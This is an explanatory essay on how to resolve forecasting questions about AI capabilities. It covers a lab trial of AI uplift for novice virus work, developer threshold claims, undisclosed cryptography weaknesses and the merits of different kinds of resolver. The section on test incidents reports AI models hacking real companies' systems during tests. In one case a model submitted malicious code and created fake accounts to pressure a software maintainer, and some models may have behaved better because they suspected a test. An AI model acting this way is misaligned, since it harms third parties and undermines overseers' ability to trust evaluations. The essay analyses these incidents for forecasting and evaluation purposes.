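The largest public trial of this kind tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The researchers had participants produce a modified adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease and which doctors use in gene therapy. An ethics board approved the trial, and a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the results.

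The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They could attempt five tasks as often as they liked, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

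The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

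Other measures were more favorable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis only after seeing how uncertain the main results were.

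The trial's result was uncertain because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent. If a resolver had thought such a doubling and no effect equally likely, learning only that the result wasn't significant would lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 percent (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95)).

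A question about whether this trial would find a significant increase in completion clearly resolves No. Whether the models of mid-2025 *could* help beginners do this work is much harder to resolve, because the trial is good evidence against a huge effect on people like these participants but does not rule out a smaller, useful one.

The substitute could overstate or understate what people can do with a model's help. The organizers provided the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks, so success wouldn't have shown that someone could complete such a project alone. But the participants may have got less out of the models than other people would. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

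The result is also weak evidence about later models. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill in using them are changing. Newer models can usually do what older ones did, so a large benefit in 2025 would have been good evidence that late-2026 models could help at least as much, but the lack of a clear benefit is weaker evidence that they couldn't help. To resolve a question about 2026 models, someone would have to repeat the trial with them, preferably with more participants or easier tasks.

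### A developer's decision that it has met a threshold

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't, and some have promised stricter safeguards once their models reach certain thresholds. OpenAI, for example, said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI initially restricted the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. A question writer can use such a decision as a source, but a developer may make the decision before observing the capability.

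One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which the company's models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In a securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had reached this threshold. It based the decision on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the policy allows this because the threshold's wording, "observe or expect," covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects.

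Suppose one forecasting question is "Will Anthropic say by November 10, 2026 that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress?" It resolves Yes, and the resolver only has to read the filing. Suppose another is "Will AI have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic by November 10, 2026?" The resolver can't settle that question from the filing, because it contains the company's forecast of a doubling, which may not have happened yet.

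A question about a particular model would also resolve differently. The day before the filing, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

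The best outside evidence on the second question comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

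These figures are too close to 2 to resolve a question that requires a doubling, and they depend on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

The answer also depends on how the question describes AI's causal role. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. Read strictly, "AI has doubled the pace" would then resolve No. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling.

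On a policy-style reading, there is a good case for resolving Yes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra also distinguishes this threshold from doubling researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on computing power, and new ideas get harder to find, so AI might have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress. A question about whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers twice as productive could have resolved Yes much earlier.

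Other people can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that this makes the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies speed up too. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. A resolver who doesn't have to rule immediately should wait for evidence like that.

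METR's assessment is still worth more than Anthropic's word alone, because METR saw the private data, reached its own conclusions and publicly disagreed with the company. Anthropic reported in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the private version of that report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations nevertheless leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

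Threshold decisions can therefore come too early or too late for a forecasting question. A cautious developer may act on an expectation that turns out to be wrong. A developer may also notice a change only after it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of its filing that it had done this. The internal evidence may also be poor. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

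A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic reworded its definition of this threshold in April 2026, though it said the change wasn't significant. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. A question that relies on a developer's policy should name the version and copy the definition into its criteria. It should also state whether a decision based on expectations counts.

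### Weaknesses in cryptography that nobody will describe

Outsiders knew what Anthropic was measuring with its threshold, but they know much less about a discovery that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics but posed no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

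A resolver should normally ask for records before accepting a developer's bare claim, but this claim has more support than most. The companies are rivals, and they reported their findings to the US government, which referred to the discoveries in a public warning three days before the joint statement. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The briefing means the British confirmation isn't fully independent, but the agency had little reason to endorse a false claim by two American companies.

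That is enough to resolve a question as Yes if it asks whether researchers working with AI will find a new weakness in widely used cryptography by the end of 2026. Demanding a published proof would be unreasonable unless the criteria required one, because publishing it could help attackers.

Many similar questions remain open. A question about whether AI can break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, can't resolve Yes based on a statement that names no algorithm. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings don't break RSA-2048. A question with a September 30 deadline is also unresolved because the companies said only that they made the discoveries "in recent months."

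The companies also did not explain how much of the work the models did. They wrote that *researchers* found the weaknesses while testing models. A model might have found one from a single instruction, or experts might have guided it for weeks. Resolving a question about whether an AI system would make such a discovery on its own therefore requires more evidence.

Even the seriousness of the weaknesses is unclear. On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be accurate if an attack is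 possible in principle but would take years to make practical. A resolver shouldn't treat the more alarming wording as a measurement of how serious the weaknesses are.

Published results are much easier to judge. In July 2026, Anthropic described two attacks its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and the other attacked a simplified version of the AES cipher in a new way. Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that outsiders can easily check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only makes code-breaking somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts must still check that it proves the right statement.

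A developer could let outsiders check some secret attacks without revealing its methods. For an attack that recovers keys, an independent cryptographer could create a new key pair and ask the developer to find the private key. Success would prove the ability but also reveal which kind of key was vulnerable, so the test might have to be private. To prove when it made its findings, the developer could write them up and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that day, as it could for a secret scaffold. A forecasting question could accept either method, or a signed statement from a named government agency that had examined the attack.

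The absence of a public result is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if developers withhold their findings or stop looking for them. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research.

### When a test reaches a real system

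Sometimes a model demonstrates a dangerous ability because a test meant to be safe goes wrong. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had left the models connected to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

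These incidents are strong evidence of ability because nobody built the targets for a test. A skeptic therefore can't object, as they could with an ordinary test, that the organizers made the target unrealistically easy. A question about whether an AI system would break into a real company's network by the end of 2026 resolves Yes, provided the criteria don't require that anyone intended the break-in.

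But these incidents don't show how reliable the ability is. Four successes could come from 40 attempts on real systems or from 40,000, and the systems that the models entered may have been unusually poorly protected. The incidents also don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do, because developers often turn off safeguards for such tests. A question that requires a certain success rate, or success against well-defended networks, needs a planned test on an isolated copy. The tester also has to check directly that the copy is isolated, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation may still be connected to the internet.

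Propensity is harder to judge. The testers had asked the models to hack something, so the incidents don't show that a model would attack a company during unrelated work. But the testers hadn't asked them to attack outsiders, and Anthropic didn't blame the set-up error alone. It judged that the models had recklessly dismissed signs that their surroundings were real, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

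A tester can check whether the false belief caused the attacks by replaying the situation and changing one detail at a time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, did this after a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

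This makes a simple misunderstanding a less convincing explanation, at least in that scenario. It doesn't give a rate for ordinary use, where the instructions, tools and safeguards are different. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they had become less inclined to attack or behaved better because they suspected a test.

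Traders could therefore disagree about how these incidents affect a question that asks whether an AI system will attack a real company "of its own accord". No is the better answer, since the phrase normally means that nobody asked for an attack at all, and people had assigned these models a hacking task. A trader could still argue for Yes because nobody had chosen the victims. A question writer who wants to include such cases should instead ask whether a system will attack a target that its operators hadn't authorized.

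## Choosing who decides and handling disputed cases

When traders disagree about a phrase such as "of its own accord", someone needs the authority to interpret it. A question writer can choose among several kinds of resolver, and the choice can affect the answer as much as the wording does.

| Resolver | Main strength | Typical failure | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named outside source | Anyone can look up the answer | The source is wrong, late or gone | A company may be reporting on itself |
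| Platform staff | Experience with similar cases | Little time for any one question | A real-money platform wants to keep its customers |
| The question's author | Knows the question's purpose | Vague rules, or loss of interest | May trade on the question |
| Parties to a bet | Know what they disagreed about | Deadlock | Each gains by winning |
| Expert panel | Can judge technical evidence | Hard to assemble years later | Experts may work for the companies they judge |
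| Token holders | No single company decides | Voters follow the expected majority | Voters may have bets on the outcome |
| AI agents | Fast and cheap | Poor at confirming that something didn't happen | Their developer may be the subject of the question |

### When the named source is wrong or late

When a question names its source, the resolver only has to look up the answer at the right time. Polymarket's rules for Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* use the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks AI models. If the site is down, the market stays open until it returns. The rules break a tie alphabetically only if the companies' exact scores are also tied. In a similar market for the end of 2025, Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, a tie would have gone to the company whose name came first in the alphabet.

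Such details don't help if the source is wrong. In early 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether DOGE, a US government cost-cutting project, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The market was supposed to resolve Yes if doge-tracker.com showed more than that amount. The site did, but its figures came from false claims by DOGE. Polymarket then decided the site was unreliable, closed the market and refunded all losses, according to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025).

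Traders had a good case for Yes if they had relied on the written rule, and for No if they cared about actual cuts. The writer could have prevented the dispute by stating whether the question was about the website or the contracts. Under the default in Metaculus' *FAQ*, administrators try to replace a source that is defunct or in error with an equivalent one, and may annul the question if they can't. A writer who wants to use the source's figure even if it is wrong has to say so.

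A reliable source can still be too slow. A 2025 Polymarket contract, reproduced by Struct, was about whether anyone would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems. It required an announcement from the Clay Mathematics Institute that it had awarded a prize, "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved."

A contract with the same rule and a deadline at the end of 2026 would now be hard to resolve. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. Two organizations that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. The institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dagens PS's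 *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller* explains that its rules require publication in a journal and then at least two years of scrutiny, so an award before late 2028 is very unlikely. The institute's president called the proof "an announcement of historic significance." A trader could cite that remark in favor of Yes, but it isn't an official statement that the problem is solved.

Two Manifold questions about the same achievement require different evidence. *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* doesn't require the institute's recognition, so a resolver could rule on it now. The resolver would still have to decide whether AI solved the problem, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* requires a peer-reviewed paper or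 a submission that the institute has accepted, and it limits how much people may contribute.

Naming several sources and a fallback reduces both risks. Polymarket's contract on the 2024 US presidential election required the Associated Press, Fox and NBC to name the same winner, as Fortune (2024) reported. If they disagreed, the contract would stay open until the inauguration. A question about an AI capability could similarly require two of three named testing organizations to agree, and otherwise go to a panel.

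### Staff, authors and the parties to a bet

Platform staff can handle situations that the criteria don't cover, and they can apply the same policy to thousands of questions. Metaculus corrects a ruling that turns out to have been wrong given the information available at the time. It applies a higher standard of evidence to complaints about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. This gives forecasters a reason to point out ambiguities early instead of waiting to see which reading would help them.

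Staff have limited time and expertise. Someone who resolves questions about elections and hurricanes may not know whether a scaffold gives a model too much help. A question's author may know more and can answer traders as problems come up, as the Pokémon question's author did. But an author may lose interest or interpret vague rules to favor their own bet. A promise not to trade, like Pfau's, removes the direct financial conflict.

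The parties to a bet have the most obvious conflict of interest, so a concession from one of them is convincing. Christiano's acknowledgment that an AI had won gold was strong evidence because it went against his own forecast. Bettors who don't trust each other to concede should name a third person to break a deadlock, or agree on a fallback such as Christiano's, which was to resolve the question as a probability.

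### Panels of experts

Metaculus uses a Resolution Council, a person or panel that rules on how a question resolves, only for questions that could be among the top 1 percent in impact. Metaculus may replace a council member who is no longer available, which matters for AI questions that stay open for decades.

An earlier project tried to provide a panel for every forecasting platform. The panel, called the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, consisted of volunteers with technical expertise in AI. Terraform and Goldhaber introduced it in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, along with a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions.

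The council's founders wanted it to rule on untested abilities, much as a counterfactual clause requires. For example, it could decide whether the AI technology of 2020, with a stated budget, would almost certainly have been enough to build a system that taught itself to play the board game Othello better than any human.

The council's founders planned to start with at least five members, who would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. Members wouldn't have to give reasons. A platform could submit a request and hear within a week whether the council would take it on.

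The council doesn't seem to have lasted. It began as a trial, with a first round of about a year. It is unclear whether it ever settled a disputed question. Its request form is still online, with placeholder text at the top.

Even if the council had survived, a majority vote would have been a poor way to settle questions about untested abilities. Suppose three of five experts think there is a 55 percent chance that a system could do a task, and the other two think the chance is 10 percent. The vote is three to two for Yes, but the average probability is 37 percent. If the criteria allow a probability as the ruling, the panel should average its members' estimates. It should also publish its reasons so that forecasters on later questions know how it interprets terms.

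### Votes by token holders

Markets on Polymarket's international platform that have been disputed twice are settled by a UMA vote, in which each token counts as one vote. Token holders argue about the case on the chat service Discord, voting lasts 48 to 96 hours, and trading continues in the meantime. Devor (2026) explains in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* that voters on the losing side forfeit part of their tokens to the winners. Only about 0.2 percent of Polymarket's markets reach a UMA vote.

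The penalty encourages voters to take the decision seriously, but it rewards them for agreeing with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. A voter who is 80 percent sure that Yes is correct, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that most votes will go to No, is more likely to keep their tokens by voting No.

A market on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president Xi Jinping in March 2026 shows how this can work. Trump had told reporters that they had spoken, but Chinese state media didn't confirm it. On March 29, a voter with roughly 10 percent of the votes announced support for Yes, and the price of Yes rose as high as 96.5 percent. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Although the evidence about the conversation had hardly changed, dozens of voters switched sides after this statement, and the market resolved No.

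Many voters also have bets on the outcome. Devor reviewed 50 randomly chosen markets that UMA votes had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. A Wall Street Journal analysis, in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, found voters with a financial stake in only about one in five disputes over a year. The two analyses covered different periods and sets of disputes, so the true share is uncertain, but the conflict isn't rare. The Journal also found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes in most disputes.

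UMA's founder replied that the votes in Devor's sample hadn't changed any outcome. That may be true of the vote counts, but voters with a stake in the outcome can also sway others during the debate. One voter who regularly bet on disputed markets defended the practice, saying that people without a stake spend five minutes at most on research. This is a serious objection to putting technical questions to a vote at all, because five minutes isn't enough to work out whether a COBOL test met its conditions.

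Another risk is that bettors in a very large market could have more at stake than the tokens that decide its outcome are worth. In May 2026, all UMA tokens together were worth about $46 million. The next month, a dispute began over whether an interim agreement with Iran was "permanent" enough for a Polymarket contract that Dina (2026) values at $345 million in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. The real gap would be smaller, because buying enough tokens to control a vote would raise their price, and trading volume overstates how much money depends on the ruling. In March 2025, one wallet cast about a quarter of the votes in a $7 million market on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States. The market resolved Yes although there was no deal, and Polymarket declined to give refunds, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns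 As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*.

### AI agents as resolvers

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company FutureSearch that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. AI agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other agents kept only those they rated as good forecasting problems, unambiguous, and almost certain to be resolvable by an AI agent. After removing duplicates, the system had 1,499 questions that would resolve by the end of 2025.

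In January 2026, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 broke the ties. An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, spending an average of 13 minutes on each.

The system had made four errors: two answers were wrong, and two questions should have been annulled. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent (95 percent interval 1.6 to 9.8). They estimate that 3.9 percent of the questions should have been annulled (interval 1.1 to 8.4), compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus, where people write most of the questions.

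This is an impressive result for resolving ordinary news questions, but the comparison with Metaculus is too favorable to the system. The agents had discarded about nine-tenths of their drafts, and every remaining question covered less than three months. Many Metaculus questions cover years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or an assumption to fail. Outside forecasters also rated 149 of the system's questions and considered 8.1 percent ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

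The agents rarely recognized questions that nobody could properly resolve. They annulled five of the 1,499, although the estimated rate implies that they should have annulled about 58. They also had trouble confirming that an event hadn't happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results as proof that the Treasury hadn't done so.

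Questions about AI capabilities would expose both weaknesses, since the best evidence is often missing or buried in a long report. None of the 12 topics in FutureSearch's set was AI. An AI resolver may also have to judge its own developer, as Gemini would in a market on which company has the best model. Bias isn't inevitable, since Claude gave an F to the forecast about code that its own developer's chief executive made. Still, a question writer can avoid the suspicion of bias by using models from several companies. For now, AI agents are better suited to collecting evidence on a capability question than to ruling on it. Forecasters on a Metaculus (2023) question gave a 70 percent chance that AI would be resolving the platform's binary questions by 2030.

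### What to do when the answer is unclear

Suppose the university reports that the September model translated eight of ten COBOL programs, exactly the pass mark. A month later, someone notices that one of the checks for the eighth program didn't work, so the translation may or may not be correct.

The resolver can apply the criteria literally. They require a translation to pass "every check in a set that the organizers wrote," and this one did, so the question resolves Yes. That ruling is right if careful readers would agree that the text covers the case, but here they might not, because a broken check can't really be passed.

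If the university is already repairing the check, it is better to wait. The resolver should announce a final date and what happens if there is no news by then. Without a final date, the question can stay open until somebody proves a Yes, and no evidence will ever be enough to resolve it No.

If nobody plans to repair the check, the resolver can commission the work. Running one corrected check on a saved translation costs far less than the original test, and it doesn't give the model another attempt. The resolver should state what result will count as Yes before anyone runs the check.

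If the university has deleted the translation, none of this is possible, and the resolver has to either annul the question or estimate the probability that the translation was correct.

### Ruling a probability

Suppose the resolver reads the records, thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the eighth translation was correct, and rules 0.6. Under squared error, the penalty for a forecast *f* is (*f* − *r*)², where *r* is the ruling. The penalty for a forecast of 0.8 is therefore (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. If the resolver had ruled No (*r* = 0), the penalty would have been 0.64.

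Before the ruling, the best forecast is the average of the possible rulings, weighted by their probabilities. If *m* is that average, a forecast *f* has an expected squared error of (*f* − *m*)² plus the variance of the ruling. The forecaster can't affect the variance, so the expected error is lowest when *f* equals *m*. If a forecaster assigns a 50 percent chance to Yes, a 30 percent chance to No and a 20 percent chance to a ruling of 0.6, the best forecast is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62.

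A well-judged probability ruling also preserves the average differences between forecasters' scores. With a ruling of 0.6, a forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty 0.04 larger than a forecast of 0.6. If the true answer could be found, and had a 60 percent chance of being Yes, the average penalties would be 0.28 and 0.24, which is the same gap, but the actual scores would also depend on luck.

Resolving a disputed question to a probability works only if the resolver's estimate is good. A resolver who rules 0.5 in every hard case out of caution teaches forecasters to move their forecasts toward 0.5. A resolver who starts from the market price repeats the traders' opinion, so it is better to write down an estimate before looking at the price. The resolver also needs to separate doubt about the facts from doubt about the wording. If there is a 60 percent chance that a translation worked, a ruling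 of 0.6 is reasonable. If the translation certainly worked but 60 percent of readers think the criteria allow it, the problem is the question's wording, and annulment may be fairer.

Manifold allows such rulings, as Pfau's market shows, but Metaculus doesn't allow them on binary questions.

### How annulment distorts a track record

Annulling disputed questions can bias the record of what happened, even though nobody gains or loses points. Suppose that of 100 questions about AI capabilities, 40 are clearly Yes, 50 are clearly No and 10 are disputed. If 8 of the disputed ones are truly Yes, the true rate of Yes answers is 48 percent. Annulling all 10 leaves 40 Yes answers out of 90, or 44 percent. A forecaster who gave every question a 48 percent chance was perfectly calibrated but now appears too optimistic about AI.

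| Treatment of the ten disputed questions | Recorded Yes rate |
|---|---|
| Correct ruling on each | 48% |
| Ruling of 0.8 on each | 48% |
| Annulment | 44% |
| No on each, for lack of proof | 40% |

The bias could go the other way if most disputed cases were truly No. But disputes about capabilities tend to arise when a system has done something close to the target, and those cases are the most informative about a forecaster's judgment. One Astral Codex Ten reader was especially disappointed when a favorite 2025 question, about an AI placing a Starbucks order, was annulled. A platform that publishes track records should therefore also publish the number of annulled questions and the forecasts on them.

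Annulment also changes what people should forecast. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance of happening, but if it doesn't happen, nobody can prove that it didn't, so the resolver will annul the question. The question is scored only if the answer is Yes, so the best forecast is 100 percent.

Metaculus faced this problem with a question on whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some troops entered in February, but nobody could establish how many. The question could then only have resolved as Yes or Ambiguous, so Metaculus resolved it early as Ambiguous. For the same reason, it recommends annulling a question that has no clear way to resolve as No, even if the event happens.

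### Changing a question that is already open

Clarifications can prevent disputes, but a late one can decide who wins. In the market on Strategy's bitcoin sale, the price of Yes rose to 81 percent within hours of the company's filing. It fell almost to zero after Polymarket added its note about late confirmation, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*. Polymarket may have intended that reading from the start, but it interpreted the rule when everyone could see which side would benefit.

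Metaculus considers a clarification most appropriate when a question opened recently, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the new text fills a gap without changing the meaning much. The procedure below applies the same principles.

1. Check whether the new wording would decide a case that has already happened. If it would, don't amend the question. Rule on the text that forecasters saw, or annul it if the text supports two reasonable readings.
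2. Estimate the probability of Yes under the old and new wording. If the two are almost the same, a clarification is fair. If they differ by more than a few percentage points, the new wording is really a different question.
3. Post the proposed text where every forecaster will see it, with the reason and one or two examples of how it would apply. Allow about a week for objections, as Pfau did, and disclose any bets of your own.
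4. If nobody raises a good objection, add the text to the criteria with the date. Keep the old version visible and notify everyone who has a forecast or a bet.
5. If the change is too large, leave the old question as it is. Open a new one with a different title and link the two.

For the COBOL question, a writer could clarify that a power cut counts as a hardware fault, since that hardly affects the chance of Yes. Raising the pass mark from eight programs to nine, or adding a counterfactual clause after trading has begun, requires a new question. The forecaster who valued a Yes share at 42 cents without the clause and about 70 cents with it would expect that amendment to transfer about 28 cents per share from those who had bet on No to those who had bet on Yes.
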